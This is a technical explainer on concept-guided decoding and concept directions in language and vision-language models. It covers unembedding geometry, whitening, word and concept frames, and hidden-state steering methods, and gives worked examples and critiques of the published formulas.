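# Concept-guided decoding: steering and explaining language and vision-language models with concept directions

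## What concept-guided decoding is and the parts of a model it uses

Concept-guided decoding steers the text a language model generates toward a chosen concept, such as "female" or "vegetarian", without retraining the model. At each step, the method takes the model's few most probable continuations and keeps the one that best fits the concept. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with an example in which the text so far is "I like" and the three most probable next words are "beef", "football" and "fruits". With "vegetarian" as the guiding concept, the method selects "fruits", appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next word.

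Valois and colleagues build the representation of "vegetarian" from vectors that the model already stores for words such as "meatless" and "herbivore". They use a structure they call a frame to handle words that the model splits into several pieces. They wanted to control what models write, and also to explain models by showing which concepts their text leans toward without steering. They tested the text models Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Phi 3, as well as Qwen2-VL, which also accepts images. Other researchers apply concepts at earlier points in a model's computation.

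### From a text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Gemma 2, for instance, splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit". A model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, usually 50,000 to 300,000 of them.

For each token in the input, the model looks up a vector, a list of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 numbers depending on the model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each token position and mixes in information from earlier positions, so the vector for "like" in "I like" also depends on "I". The vectors the layers compute are called hidden states, or activations. The prediction of the next token depends directly on only one of them, the last layer's hidden state at the final position, written h(x) for an input text x.

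The model also stores an output vector for every token y in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector u(y). The inner product u(y)·h(x) multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This gives the token's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total over the whole vocabulary:

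p(y|x) ∝ exp(u(y)·h(x))

Suppose the only possible tokens after "I like" are "beef", "football" and "fruits", with logits of 3, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent.

If one divides the probability of a token a by that of a token b, the total cancels:

p(a|x) / p(b|x) = exp((u(a) − u(b))·h(x))

The odds of "queen" against "king" therefore depend only on the dot product of the hidden state with the difference between the two unembedding vectors. Much of the theory behind concept directions starts from this fact.

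### Greedy decoding, top-k sampling and guided decoding

Softmax assigns a probability to every token, and a decoding method then selects the next one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is "beef". According to *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), greedy decoding can miss a better sentence that begins with a less probable token, and deterministic methods like it tend to produce repetitive text.

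Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws one at random. With k = 3 and the numbers above, it would pick "fruits" about 9% of the time. No single k suits every position. A small k excludes most of the many sensible continuations of "I like", but the same k includes unsuitable tokens after "The capital of France is", where hardly any continuations make sense.

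Concept-guided decoding keeps the shortlist of k candidates but chooses among them by how well they fit the concept instead of at random. Choosing k is still difficult, and the method cannot help with a concept that none of the candidates express. Wang and colleagues would class it as guided decoding, their term for methods in which a guidance function adjusts the next-token distribution to meet some condition. Earlier guided methods often used additional predictors. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model) pairs a language model with classifiers for the wanted attribute. FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) estimates during generation how likely the passage is to have the attribute, and shifts the logits accordingly. Valois and colleagues compute their score from the model's own vectors without training a classifier, so they can hope to learn something about the model from the score.

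### How an image reaches the language model

A vision-language model places a visual encoder and a projector in front of a language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on such models, explains the common patch-based encoder. This encoder cuts the image into small squares, turns each square's pixels into a vector, and passes the vectors through layers much like those of a language model, so that each vector comes to reflect the rest of the picture. The projector then maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for text tokens, producing visual tokens. In the design that *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes, the visual tokens go before the user's text tokens, and the language model processes the whole sequence together. Some other designs leave the text sequence unchanged and give the language model's layers access to the image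 vectors through a separate mechanism called cross-attention.

The number of visual tokens depends on the model's design. LLaVA-1.5, an open model widely used in research, divides an image into a 24 × 24 grid of patches and produces 576 visual tokens. Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

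Visual tokens, unlike text tokens, have no vocabulary. The word "yellow" has one fixed embedding, whereas two photographs of bananas never show exactly the same shade, as de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*. An object also spreads over many visual tokens. In a photograph of a snowy street from Bhattacharjee's *Concepts Are Distributions* (2026), the region around a truck takes up 150 of the 576 visual tokens. The model then computes logits from the last hidden state and the unembedding vectors, and applies softmax, as a text model does. Concept-guided decoding can therefore run on a vision-language model just as it runs on a text model.

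### Concepts as directions

Steering methods of this kind assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in one of these vector spaces, an idea that became prominent through word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained a neural network to predict words and examined the vectors it had learned. The step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so king − man + woman landed very close to queen. They tested the vectors on 8,000 grammatical questions such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", computing saw − see + return and answering with the word whose vector pointed most nearly the same way. The best vectors answered almost 40 percent correctly, while guessing would get a small fraction of one percent.

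The general claim is known as the linear representation hypothesis: a network represents a concept as a direction, and a vector that lies further along the direction carries more of the concept. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noticed that researchers had been using the phrase for three different ideas:

- *Subspace*: the differences queen − king, woman − man and so on all lie along one line.
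- *Measurement*: a linear formula applied to a hidden state gives the probability of a concept, for example that the next word will be French.
- *Intervention*: adding a vector to a hidden state changes one concept and leaves unrelated concepts as they were.

Park and colleagues then proved connections between them. The link from subspace to measurement follows from the odds formula above. If the unembedding differences for all male–female pairs point the same way, the inner product of that direction with h(x) is proportional to the log-odds of the female word over the male word in every pair, with a positive factor that may differ between pairs. The link to intervention required an inner product that puts concepts at right angles whenever each can vary without the other, as gender and language can. With this inner product, the direction that measures a concept is also the direction that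 changes it. The researchers estimated such an inner product by whitening the unembedding vectors, and found evidence for the predicted relationships in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Models do not represent every concept as a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists concepts that they represent in other shapes, such as the days of the week, which form a circle. The weaker claim that models represent some concepts as directions is almost impossible to disprove, because any concept that fails the test can be called an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to make the claim for one named concept, in one model, at one location, on one dataset. An experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the choice of concept matters. A linear classifier on the network's hidden states distinguished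 black discs from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99 percent accuracy. The hidden states did encode the discs linearly, but by whose they were rather than by colour, which the researchers had tried first.

A further complication is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its space has dimensions. De Senneville and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-VL-4B, which fits 151,936 unembedding vectors into 2,560 dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent concepts this way when few are active at once, though with some interference. The directions are only nearly at right angles, so one active concept looks like slight activity in others.

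### Three places to apply a concept

In the strict sense, concept-guided decoding uses a concept to influence which token is chosen, without changing how the model computes the logits for that token. The concept affects later steps only because the chosen token becomes part of their input.

Activation steering adds a concept direction to the text's hidden states during generation. This shifts the logits across the vocabulary and can raise words that a shortlist of three would have left out. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) computes a steering direction for a vision-language model by averaging the hidden states for ordinary images, such as a yellow banana, and separately for altered ones, such as a blue banana, then taking the difference between the two averages. *SteerVLM* (2025) also intervenes in the language part of the model, after the projector.

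A concept can also be added to the visual tokens. In the simplest version, from *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the edited token is v + α·d, where v is the original visual token, d is the concept direction and α is a number that sets the strength. Subtracting the direction suppresses the concept. Each visual token corresponds to a place in the image, so one can edit only the tokens that cover a single object. The edit happens before the language model runs, so it can affect every statement the model generates about that object.

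These methods belong side by side because they use the same kind of ingredient to answer different questions. Take a model that describes a photograph of a woman in a white coat as showing a nurse. Guiding its choice of tokens toward "man rather than woman" may change the wording of the description, but the visual tokens are still those of a photograph of a woman. To find out whether the word "nurse" depends on the gender in the image, one has to change what the language model receives from the image. (Rewriting the prompt is yet another way to influence a model, but it involves no concept direction.)

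### Control and explanation

Steering a model with a concept direction succeeds when the output moves toward the concept and stays coherent. To explain the model, the direction must also correspond to something in the model, and the model must use it in its own computation.

Successfully steering a model's output is weak evidence that a method explains how the model works, and the evidence is weakest when the concept is applied at the choice of token. A decoding rule that always picked the candidate with the most letters "e" would fill the output with "e"s without showing that the model represents the letter internally. Concept-guided decoding differs because its score comes from the model's vectors, so its success is some evidence of how those vectors relate to words. That success does not show that the model uses the same direction when it writes unguided. Valois and colleagues overlook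 this gap at one point, when they treat the method's success at making models answer harmful requests as validation of their hypothesis about how models encode words.

Conversely, a classifier that reads a concept off the hidden states shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and hold that only an intervention can test whether it is used. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a linear classifier may also separate a concept's values well even when there is no consistent direction along which to manipulate the concept.

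Park and colleagues' theorems give some reason to expect that a direction used to read a concept can also be used to change it. But the proofs concern the last layer, and experiments often find the clearest linear structure and the strongest steering in the middle layers. In visual tokens, reading and changing do not always go together. When Bhattacharjee removed an object's direction from the visual tokens covering it, the object often disappeared from LLaVA-1.5's caption. Adding the direction of an absent object made the model mention it in at most 32 percent of cases, even with the best single direction tested. Bhattacharjee's explanation is that many kinds of disturbance can destroy the representation of a truck, but creating the representation of a giraffe requires tokens that vary from patch to patch as they would for a real giraffe. If so, even a successful removal is weak evidence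 that the direction captured what the model represents as a truck.

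## Building a concept from words

Anyone with access to a model's unembedding vectors can build a concept direction by combining those of suitable words, without running the model on any text. Valois and colleagues build their concepts this way, extending an earlier method that works only for words a model stores as a single token.

### Pairs of words

The single-token method begins with a subtraction such as u(queen) − u(king). Both words are singular English nouns for a monarch, and the subtraction cancels much of what they share. Park and colleagues call two such words a counterfactual pair, meaning that they differ only in the value of one concept.

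Few pairs meet that standard. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that the step from "king" to "queen" is also a step from a k-word to a q-word, and from one playing card to the next. The step from "man" to "woman" is neither, so averaging over several pairs weakens these accidental differences. With n pairs, the direction is

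v = (1/n) Σᵢ [u(female wordᵢ) − u(male wordᵢ)],

which one then divides by its own length, because only the direction matters.

Park and colleagues built 27 contrasts like this for Llama 2, using between 4 and 63 word pairs for each. The male–female contrast had 11. To test whether the differences within a contrast pointed the same way, they left out one pair at a time, computed the direction from the rest, and measured how far the left-out pair's difference pointed along it. For 26 of the contrasts, the left-out pairs lined up with the direction much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the contrast between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

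Some concepts have no pairs. "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single token makes it untrue, so Nguyen and Leng derive directions for concepts like truthfulness from hidden states instead.

### The whitening matrix

Comparing two concept directions requires an inner product, and training does not determine which one to use. Suppose we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final hidden state by the transpose of A's inverse. All the logits stay the same, so the model generates the same text with the same probabilities. But the angles between the unembedding vectors change, so gender and language might be at right angles in one version of the model and almost parallel in the other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really several hypotheses, which differ on when two representations count as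 the same.

Park and colleagues wanted an inner product that puts independent concepts at right angles. Finding one by trial would require directions for thousands of concepts, so they made an assumption about vocabulary instead. If someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary and it turns out to be French, that reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derived a family of suitable inner products and chose the simplest:

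⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb, where M = Cov(u)⁻¹.

M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, so it gives less weight to directions in which those vectors vary a lot.

If a model has two dimensions, and its unembedding vectors have a variance of 4 along the first and 1 along the second with no correlation, then M is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/4 and 1. If gender points along (2, 1) and language along (2, −1), their ordinary inner product is 4 − 1 = 3 and their cosine is 0.6, so the two concepts look related. Under M, their inner product is 4/4 − 1 = 0. The apparent relation came entirely from the first dimension, along which all words vary widely.

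Multiplying every vector by M^½ and then using the ordinary inner product gives the same result. This multiplication is called whitening, and it makes the vocabulary vary equally in all directions.

Requiring independent concepts to be at right angles does not determine M uniquely. In a model with d dimensions, it leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them. They do have evidence that whitening improves on the ordinary inner product. In Llama 2, the ordinary product already put most independent concepts near right angles, but it made the contrast between common and rare words overlap with many unrelated concepts, and whitening shrank those overlaps. In Gemma 2B, only the whitened product reflected meaning. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a similar result with a sparse autoencoder,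 a network that breaks each vector down into a small number of features. Without whitening, the features it found in the unembedding vectors had no coherent meaning.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raise a serious objection, though, to reading much into right angles. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, they showed that whitening makes almost all vectors nearly perpendicular to each other. Their vectors for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, were close to perpendicular. So were vectors for categories filled with random objects, and vectors built from an untrained model's random unembeddings. High dimension explains much of this. In Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and typically differs from it by only about 0.02.

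Some of Park and colleagues' contrasts did overlap, notably those between languages, as related concepts should. Part of that overlap, however, arises because the contrasts share a language. If the vectors for English, French and German were equally long and perpendicular to each other, French − English and German − French would still have a cosine of −0.5. In the actual results, English–French overlapped with the other contrasts involving French and hardly at all with German–Spanish. A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence about whether two concepts are independent. A clearly positive correlation between concepts that share no words is more informative, since random directions rarely produce one.

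### Averages without pairs

"Vegetarian" and "animal" have no natural opposite to subtract. For such concepts, Valois and colleagues average the vectors of tokens that share the concept, after subtracting the average vector of the whole vocabulary, u₀:

s ∝ Σⱼ (u(yⱼ) − u₀).

The subtraction matters because adding the same vector to every unembedding vector leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so an average taken without the subtraction would include an arbitrary offset. In a difference such as queen − king, the offset cancels without this step.

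The averaging is based on the assumption that each token's vector is a weighted sum of concept vectors. The vector for "queen" might combine female, royal, noun and many others. If the tokens in the list share only "female", the other concepts vary from token to token and tend to cancel, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n tokens. But anything else the tokens share also stays in the average, so a list of female words that are all singular nouns yields a direction for "female singular noun".

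Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, use a more careful estimate. Their theory implies that "cat" and "dog" should score equally on "animal". Otherwise, pushing a text toward animals would also favour one over the other. They therefore use a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, to find a direction along which a concept's words have similar scores and stand well apart from the rest of the vocabulary. A plain average does not require the words to have similar scores.

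Subtracting one concept vector from another gives a contrast concept, such as s(female) − s(male). If the two word lists consist of matched pairs, this equals the average of the pairwise differences. Unmatched lists let the user choose words more freely, but the contrast is more likely to include unrelated differences. For example, if the female list contains "nun" and "ballerina" and the male list "soldier" and "blacksmith", the difference also contains religion, dance, war and metalwork.

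Subtraction also sets the two concepts in opposition, which their separate vectors may not do. Suppose the vectors for woman and man are equally long and perpendicular, as we would expect from Golechha and colleagues' result for joy and sadness. A text that moves toward "woman" then need not move away from "man". The contrast woman − man has a cosine of 0.71 with woman and −0.71 with man, so it penalises "man" as strongly as it rewards "woman".

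### When a word has several tokens

Everything so far requires words that are single tokens. Llama 2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so Park and colleagues had to drop it from their male–female pairs. In most of the models Valois and colleagues studied, single tokens made up under 1 percent of the lemmas, or dictionary forms, in the Open Multilingual WordNet, a linked collection of dictionaries in many languages. That figure counts dictionary entries, including rare words and whole phrases, so it understates how often a single token covers a word in ordinary text. The requirement still severely limits which concepts one can build. It excludes, for instance, "meatless" and "herbivore", two of the words for "vegetarian" in Valois and colleagues' own example.

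Averaging the vectors of a word's tokens discards their order. Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" (half) into the same tokens in reverse, so both words have the same average. Each token's vector also reflects meanings unrelated to "admit", because "ad" is an English word for an advertisement and "mit" is Polish for myth.

Valois and colleagues keep the tokens separate. They place the unembedding vectors of a word's t tokens side by side, in order, as the columns of a matrix with d rows:

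W = (u(w₁) u(w₂) … u(wₜ)).

If no column is a weighted sum of the others, this matrix is a frame in the mathematical sense, and they call it a word frame. "Admit" and "mitad" now have different representations because their matrices have the same columns in opposite orders.

The paper's theoretical argument that words must form frames is weak. It starts from the claim that no two tokens can have vectors on the same line, because one token would then be more probable than the other for every input, and the other would be useless. But if u(b) is twice u(a), b is more probable only when a's logit is positive. When a's logit is −1, b's is −2, and a is more probable. Words that repeat a token are also exceptions. If a model splits "bonbon" into "bon" and "bon", the matrix has two identical columns. The finding that over 99 percent of words have independent columns is better support, though it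 is unsurprising for two to four vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions. The calculations that follow do not need the columns to be independent.

### Comparing two words

To compare word A, with a tokens, to word B, with b tokens, Valois and colleagues match the first token with the first, the second with the second, and so on until the shorter word runs out. They add up the inner products under M and divide by the root of the product of the token counts:

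ρ(A, B) = Σⱼ aⱼᵀMbⱼ / √(a·b).

The frame correlation ρ between two words is the cosine, after whitening, between two long vectors, one for each word. Each vector is formed by stacking the word's columns, with columns of zeros added to the shorter word so that the lengths match. For single-token words, ρ is the cosine between the two tokens.

The formula stays between −1 and 1 only if every column has length one under M, a condition that Valois and colleagues leave implicit. Raw token vectors do not meet this condition, because whitened vectors have an average squared length equal to the number of dimensions (*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, 2026). Llama 2 has 4,096 dimensions, so applying the formula to its raw vectors would give single tokens an average correlation of 4,096 with themselves. The formula therefore requires dividing each column by its length under M first.

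To see how ρ behaves, let M be the identity matrix, so that the inner product is the ordinary one, and let "ad", "mit" and "apt" have the perpendicular unit vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃. Suppose the model splits "adapt" into "ad" and "apt". Then "admit" is A = (e₁, e₂) and "adapt" is B = (e₁, e₃). The first columns are identical and the second are perpendicular, so ρ = (1 + 0)/√(2·2) = 0.5. For this case and three others, the table compares ρ with the cosine between the averages of each word's token vectors.

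| Words compared | Frames | Frame correlation | Cosine of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| admit, adapt | (e₁, e₂), (e₁, e₃) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| admit, mitad | (e₁, e₂), (e₂, e₁) | 0 | 1 |
| admit, ad | (e₁, e₂), (e₁) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| admit, mit | (e₁, e₂), (e₂) | 0 | 0.71 |

Frames take the order of tokens into account, so "admit" and "mitad" go from identical to unrelated. But unrelated words that share a token can still correlate. "Admit" has a correlation of 0.71 with "ad" and 0.5 with "adapt", purely because of their spelling. A synonym such as "confess" would correlate with "admit" only if its tokens happened to resemble "ad" and "mit" in the same positions.

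Comparing tokens by position can also hide a real relation between words. If a model splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" but keeps "happy" whole, the formula compares "happy" with "un", and the second token of "unhappy" isn't compared with anything. A language that puts the main part of a word first will look more consistent under this formula than one that begins its words with prefixes.

Even when every matched pair of tokens is identical, the correlation between two words of different lengths cannot exceed the square root of the shorter length divided by the longer.

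A one-token word can score at most 0.5 against a four-token word, however close their meanings are. A low score may therefore reflect how a model splits words into tokens.

### The concept frame

A concept frame is the average of the word frames in a list. Valois and colleagues define it as a Fréchet mean, the point with the smallest total squared distance to a set of points. For ordinary vectors this is the familiar average. For frames, the squared distance between a word W of t tokens and a concept frame S of width m is

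t + m − 2 Σⱼ wⱼᵀMsⱼ.

The token counts are fixed, so minimising the total distance means maximising the sum of inner products. Let W̄ be the sum of all the word matrices, with shorter words padded with zeros. The task is then to find the S that maximises the trace of W̄ᵀMS, the sum of the inner products between matching columns.

This task has a solution only if the columns of S are limited in length, since lengthening them would otherwise raise the score indefinitely. Valois and colleagues describe the allowed frames as those with independent columns, which doesn't limit their length, but their solution requires orthonormal columns (of length one and at right angles to each other). With that condition, the task is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Peter Schönemann solved in 1966 using the singular value decomposition, a way of factoring any matrix into a rotation, a set of stretches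 and another rotation.

In a form that keeps the dimensions consistent, the procedure is:

1. Multiply each token vector by M^½ and scale it to length one.
2. Add columns of zeros to each word until it is as wide as the longest word in the list, which has m tokens.
3. Add the word matrices together. The sum has d rows and m columns.
4. Factor the sum as PΣQᵀ, where P is d × m with orthonormal columns, Σ is an m × m diagonal matrix of stretches, and Q is an m × m orthogonal matrix.
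5. Drop the stretches. The concept frame is PQᵀ, again d × m.

The published version factors the m × d matrix W̄ᵀM as UΣVᵀ and gives UVᵀ as the frame. This is also m × d, so the frame must be the transpose, VUᵀ. The columns of VUᵀ are orthonormal under the ordinary inner product, but the frame correlation requires them to have length one under M. Whitening at the start, as above, removes the mismatch.

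For "admit" and "adapt", the sum is (2e₁, e₂ + e₃). Its columns are already at right angles, with lengths 2 and √2, so dropping the stretches scales each to length one and gives the concept frame (e₁, (e₂ + e₃)/√2). "Admit" and "adapt" each have a correlation of (1 + 0.71)/2, or about 0.85, with this frame. The one-token word "ad" has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

When the columns of the sum are not at right angles, the procedure makes them perpendicular. For example, if the first and second columns have equal lengths and are 45 degrees apart, it turns each one outward by 22.5 degrees. This is odd for a concept such as "female", where one might expect the first and second tokens of many words to point in similar directions.

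Dropping the stretches has a larger consequence. They measure how strongly the words in the list support each column, and without them the procedure treats weakly and strongly supported columns alike. For example, a list might contain 99 one-token words that all have the vector e₁, and one two-token word (e₁, e₄). The sum is (100e₁, e₄), and the concept frame is (e₁, e₄). The two-token word fits this frame perfectly, while the other 99 reach only 0.71. By the method's own measure of distance, the one-column frame (e₁) would be a far better average, with a total squared distance of 1 instead of 99. The procedure cannot produce it, because it fixes the frame's width at that of the longest word.

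Real lists are less extreme, but the same thing happens whenever only a few words reach the full width. In a list of "woman", "queen" and "princess", where Llama 2 splits "princess" into two tokens, the second column of the concept frame would come from "cess" alone. In most of their experiments, Valois and colleagues use only lemmas of at most four tokens, which keeps long phrases from adding many such columns.

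### Contrast frames

To contrast two concept frames A and B, Valois and colleagues find the orthonormal frame closest to B − A. This is the same Procrustes problem as before, with B − A in place of the sum of word matrices. In the whitened space, if B − A = PΣQᵀ, the contrast frame is PQᵀ. The published formula needs the same transposition as before. Swapping the two concepts reverses the sign, so "man rather than woman" is the negative of "woman rather than man". With frames of width one, the result is the normalised difference of two vectors, as in the single-token method.

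The two frames must have the same width to be subtracted. If one is wider, the narrower one can be padded with zeros, but the last columns of the contrast then come from only one concept.

Dropping the stretches causes a problem here too. Let A = (e₁, e₃) and B = (e₁, e₂), two concepts whose words begin alike. Their difference is (0, e₂ − e₃). The second column of the contrast frame is (e₂ − e₃)/√2, but the first could be any unit vector orthogonal to it, since all of them fit equally well. In a real model the two first columns would differ slightly, and the procedure would scale that difference up to length one. A contrast between closely related concepts, the kind people most want, can therefore give as much weight to noise in one column as to a real difference in another.

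Valois and colleagues also interpret the contrast frame geometrically, as an approximation of the direction of the shortest path from A to B at the path's midpoint. In their proof, they write B as A multiplied by an m × m rotation, which is possible only if the columns of both frames span the same subspace. The frames of two different concepts will seldom meet this condition. Even without this interpretation, the contrast frame is well defined as the closest orthonormal frame to a difference.

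### Word lists from WordNet

Valois and colleagues use WordNet to decide which words belong to a concept. WordNet groups words that share a dictionary sense into sets called synsets. For example, the synset car.n.01, named for the first sense of "car" as a noun, includes "automobile" and "auto". The Open Multilingual WordNet links synsets across languages, so car.n.01 also includes the Spanish words "coche" and "automóvil". Valois and colleagues averaged the word frames in each synset, using only languages that the model supports, and built over 100,000 concept frames without writing word lists by hand.

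The method covers many more concepts than Park and colleagues' earlier work on hierarchical concepts, which also used WordNet but only with single tokens. They required at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary for each synset, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. To reach 50, they counted every word below a synset in WordNet's hierarchy, so that "dog" counted toward both "mammal" and "animal", and they added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms.

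A list of synonyms in any one language usually has far fewer than 50 words. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of words, so a concept built from four words has about three and a half times the error of one built from 50, if the words are otherwise comparable. Translations lengthen the list and help cancel features peculiar to one language, but different languages split their words at different points, and the frame matches the resulting pieces by position.

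Words close together in WordNet's hierarchy also tend to occur together in text, which is some reason to expect the dictionary's groupings to appear in a model's vectors. Nava and Wyart (2026) start from this observation in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They proved that, under certain conditions, word vectors learned from co-occurrence statistics separate broad categories first and then progressively finer ones. They confirmed the pattern in word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, and also found it in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. Agreement between WordNet and a model can thus come from which words appear together, without any special mechanism in the model for representing categories.

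A synset's label is more precise than the vectors behind it, because WordNet lists a word with several senses in several synsets, while the model has only one unembedding vector for each token. The frame for "ad" is the same whether the word is in a synset about advertising or is a fragment of something else in Polish, Spanish or English. Only the other words in the synset can move the average toward the intended meaning, and a small synset has few of them. Valois and colleagues acknowledge that WordNet's groupings may not match the model's own and can produce noisy concepts. They suggest that defining concepts from a model's activations could be far more precise but would take more resources.

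## Building a concept from the model's hidden states

Valois and colleagues expect that hidden states could make concepts more precise because they reflect context. The hidden state for "ad" in "she placed an ad" depends on the words before it, unlike the token's unembedding vector. The hidden state at the end of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence, so a concept can be built even if no single word expresses it. This approach requires choosing suitable text and running the model on it.

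### Difference in means

The most widely used method, difference in means, takes two sets of prompts that contrast in one concept, such as sentences about women (set A) and sentences about men (set B). One runs the model on every prompt, records a hidden state from one layer, and subtracts the average for B from the average for A:

v = (1/|A|) Σ_A hₗ(x) − (1/|B|) Σ_B hₗ(x),

where hₗ(x) is the hidden state at layer l for prompt x. Most researchers take the hidden state at the last token, the only position that can draw on the whole prompt. The formula resembles the one for word pairs, but the prompts need not come in pairs or contain any particular word. "The earth is flat" can simply go into the untruthful set.

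Every layer yields a different vector. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) describes how researchers often try steering with each vector and keep the one that works best, which can take far more computation than calculating the averages.

As with unmatched word lists, the vector picks up any other difference between the two sets, such as more mentions of hospitals in the sentences about women. Adding more sentences of the same kind won't fix this. The method also gives every prompt the same weight, whether it is about a pregnant woman or about someone whose gender the model can barely predict.

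### Weighting prompts by the model's own probabilities

Cyberey and colleagues' alternative, the weighted mean difference, sorts and weights the prompts by the model's output. They took sentences that ChatGPT had written with gendered vocabulary and replaced the explicit gender words in half of the sentences with neutral ones. They then asked each of eight open models which gender a sentence described, and supplied the start of the answer, for example "The gender described is". The disparity score s(x), which lies between −1 and 1, is the total probability of next tokens such as "female", "she" and "woman" minus the total for tokens such as "male", "he" and "man". Prompts scoring above 0.05 went into the female set A, those below −0.05 into the male set B, and the rest into a neutral set.

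If h₀ is the average hidden state of the neutral prompts, the female vector is

a = Σ_A s(x)(hₗ(x) − h₀) / Σ_A s(x).

A prompt with a score of 0.9 therefore counts nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1. The same formula over B gives the male vector b, since the negative scores cancel. The concept direction is the difference between the two after scaling each to length one:

v = a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖.

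Without the scaling, h₀ would cancel out in the subtraction and the neutral prompts would have no effect. Suppose that a is (4, 0) and b is (0, 1), so that female prompts lie four times as far from the neutral point as male ones. The plain difference a − b is (4, −1), which is nearly the female vector alone, and a typical male prompt has a projection of only −0.24 on it (after scaling it to length one). The scaled version points along (1, −1), and the male prompt's projection is −0.71. This may partly explain why, in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, difference in means gave some male-leaning prompts a female projection, while the weighted version treated the two sides more evenly.

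Cyberey and colleagues used 800 prompts for each gender and up to 800 neutral ones. To choose a layer, they checked on separate prompts how often the sign of the projection disagreed with the disparity score, giving more weight to disagreements where the score was large. This method avoids a steering run at every layer and could also be used with plain difference in means.

In six of the eight models, the projections correlated more closely with the disparity score than difference-in-means projections did, and the two methods tied in the other two models. The correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.88 in the Qwen model and from 0.84 to 0.98 in Llama 3.1 8B. These gains are less impressive than they look, because the method also uses the disparity score to weight its examples. They also do not show that the model's sorting is better than human labels, because both methods used prompts sorted by the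 disparity score. The comparison covers only the weights and the neutral mean.

The method replaces labels with two lists of answer words, so it only works for concepts a model can name in its next token. It also ties the direction to naming the concept. The best layers were late ones, such as layer 25 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, where a direction may reflect the word the model is about to produce as much as the person in the sentence.

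The neutral point can also shift when the text changes. Cyberey and colleagues applied the direction from the smallest Qwen model to sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. The projections still correlated with the model's preference for "she" or "he", at 0.82, but most were positive, even for many sentences where the model preferred "he". Subtracting the average hidden state of a third of the new sentences largely corrected this. Anyone who reads a positive projection as "female" in a new kind of text therefore needs to find the zero point again. (In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) use the same extraction to audit decisions, after rescaling the vector so that strengths between −1 and 1 match the range of disparity scores.)

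### SAND: one vote for each pair

Nguyen and Leng also use matched pairs and look for the direction that best explains them under a statistical model. Each pair consists of a prompt that has the property and one that lacks it, such as a question with a true answer and the same question with a false one. Let δᵢ be the difference between the two hidden states of pair i. Nguyen and Leng divide each δᵢ by its length and assume that the resulting unit vectors scatter around the true concept direction μ according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. Its density at a unit vector z is proportional to exp(κμ·z), where κ sets how tightly the vectors cluster around μ.

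For any positive κ, the likelihood of all the pairs is greatest when μ·Σᵢ(δᵢ/‖δᵢ‖) is greatest, and a unit vector μ achieves this by pointing the same way as the sum. The maximum-likelihood direction is therefore

v ∝ Σᵢ δᵢ/‖δᵢ‖.

Nguyen and Leng call this the Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences, or SAND. It differs from the mean of the differences only in that it first scales each difference to the same length, so pairs with large differences don't count for more. With two pairs whose differences are (10, 0) and (0, 1), the mean points along (10, 1) and SAND along (1, 1). Which is better depends on whether a large difference signals a clear example of the concept or an irrelevant change in wording.

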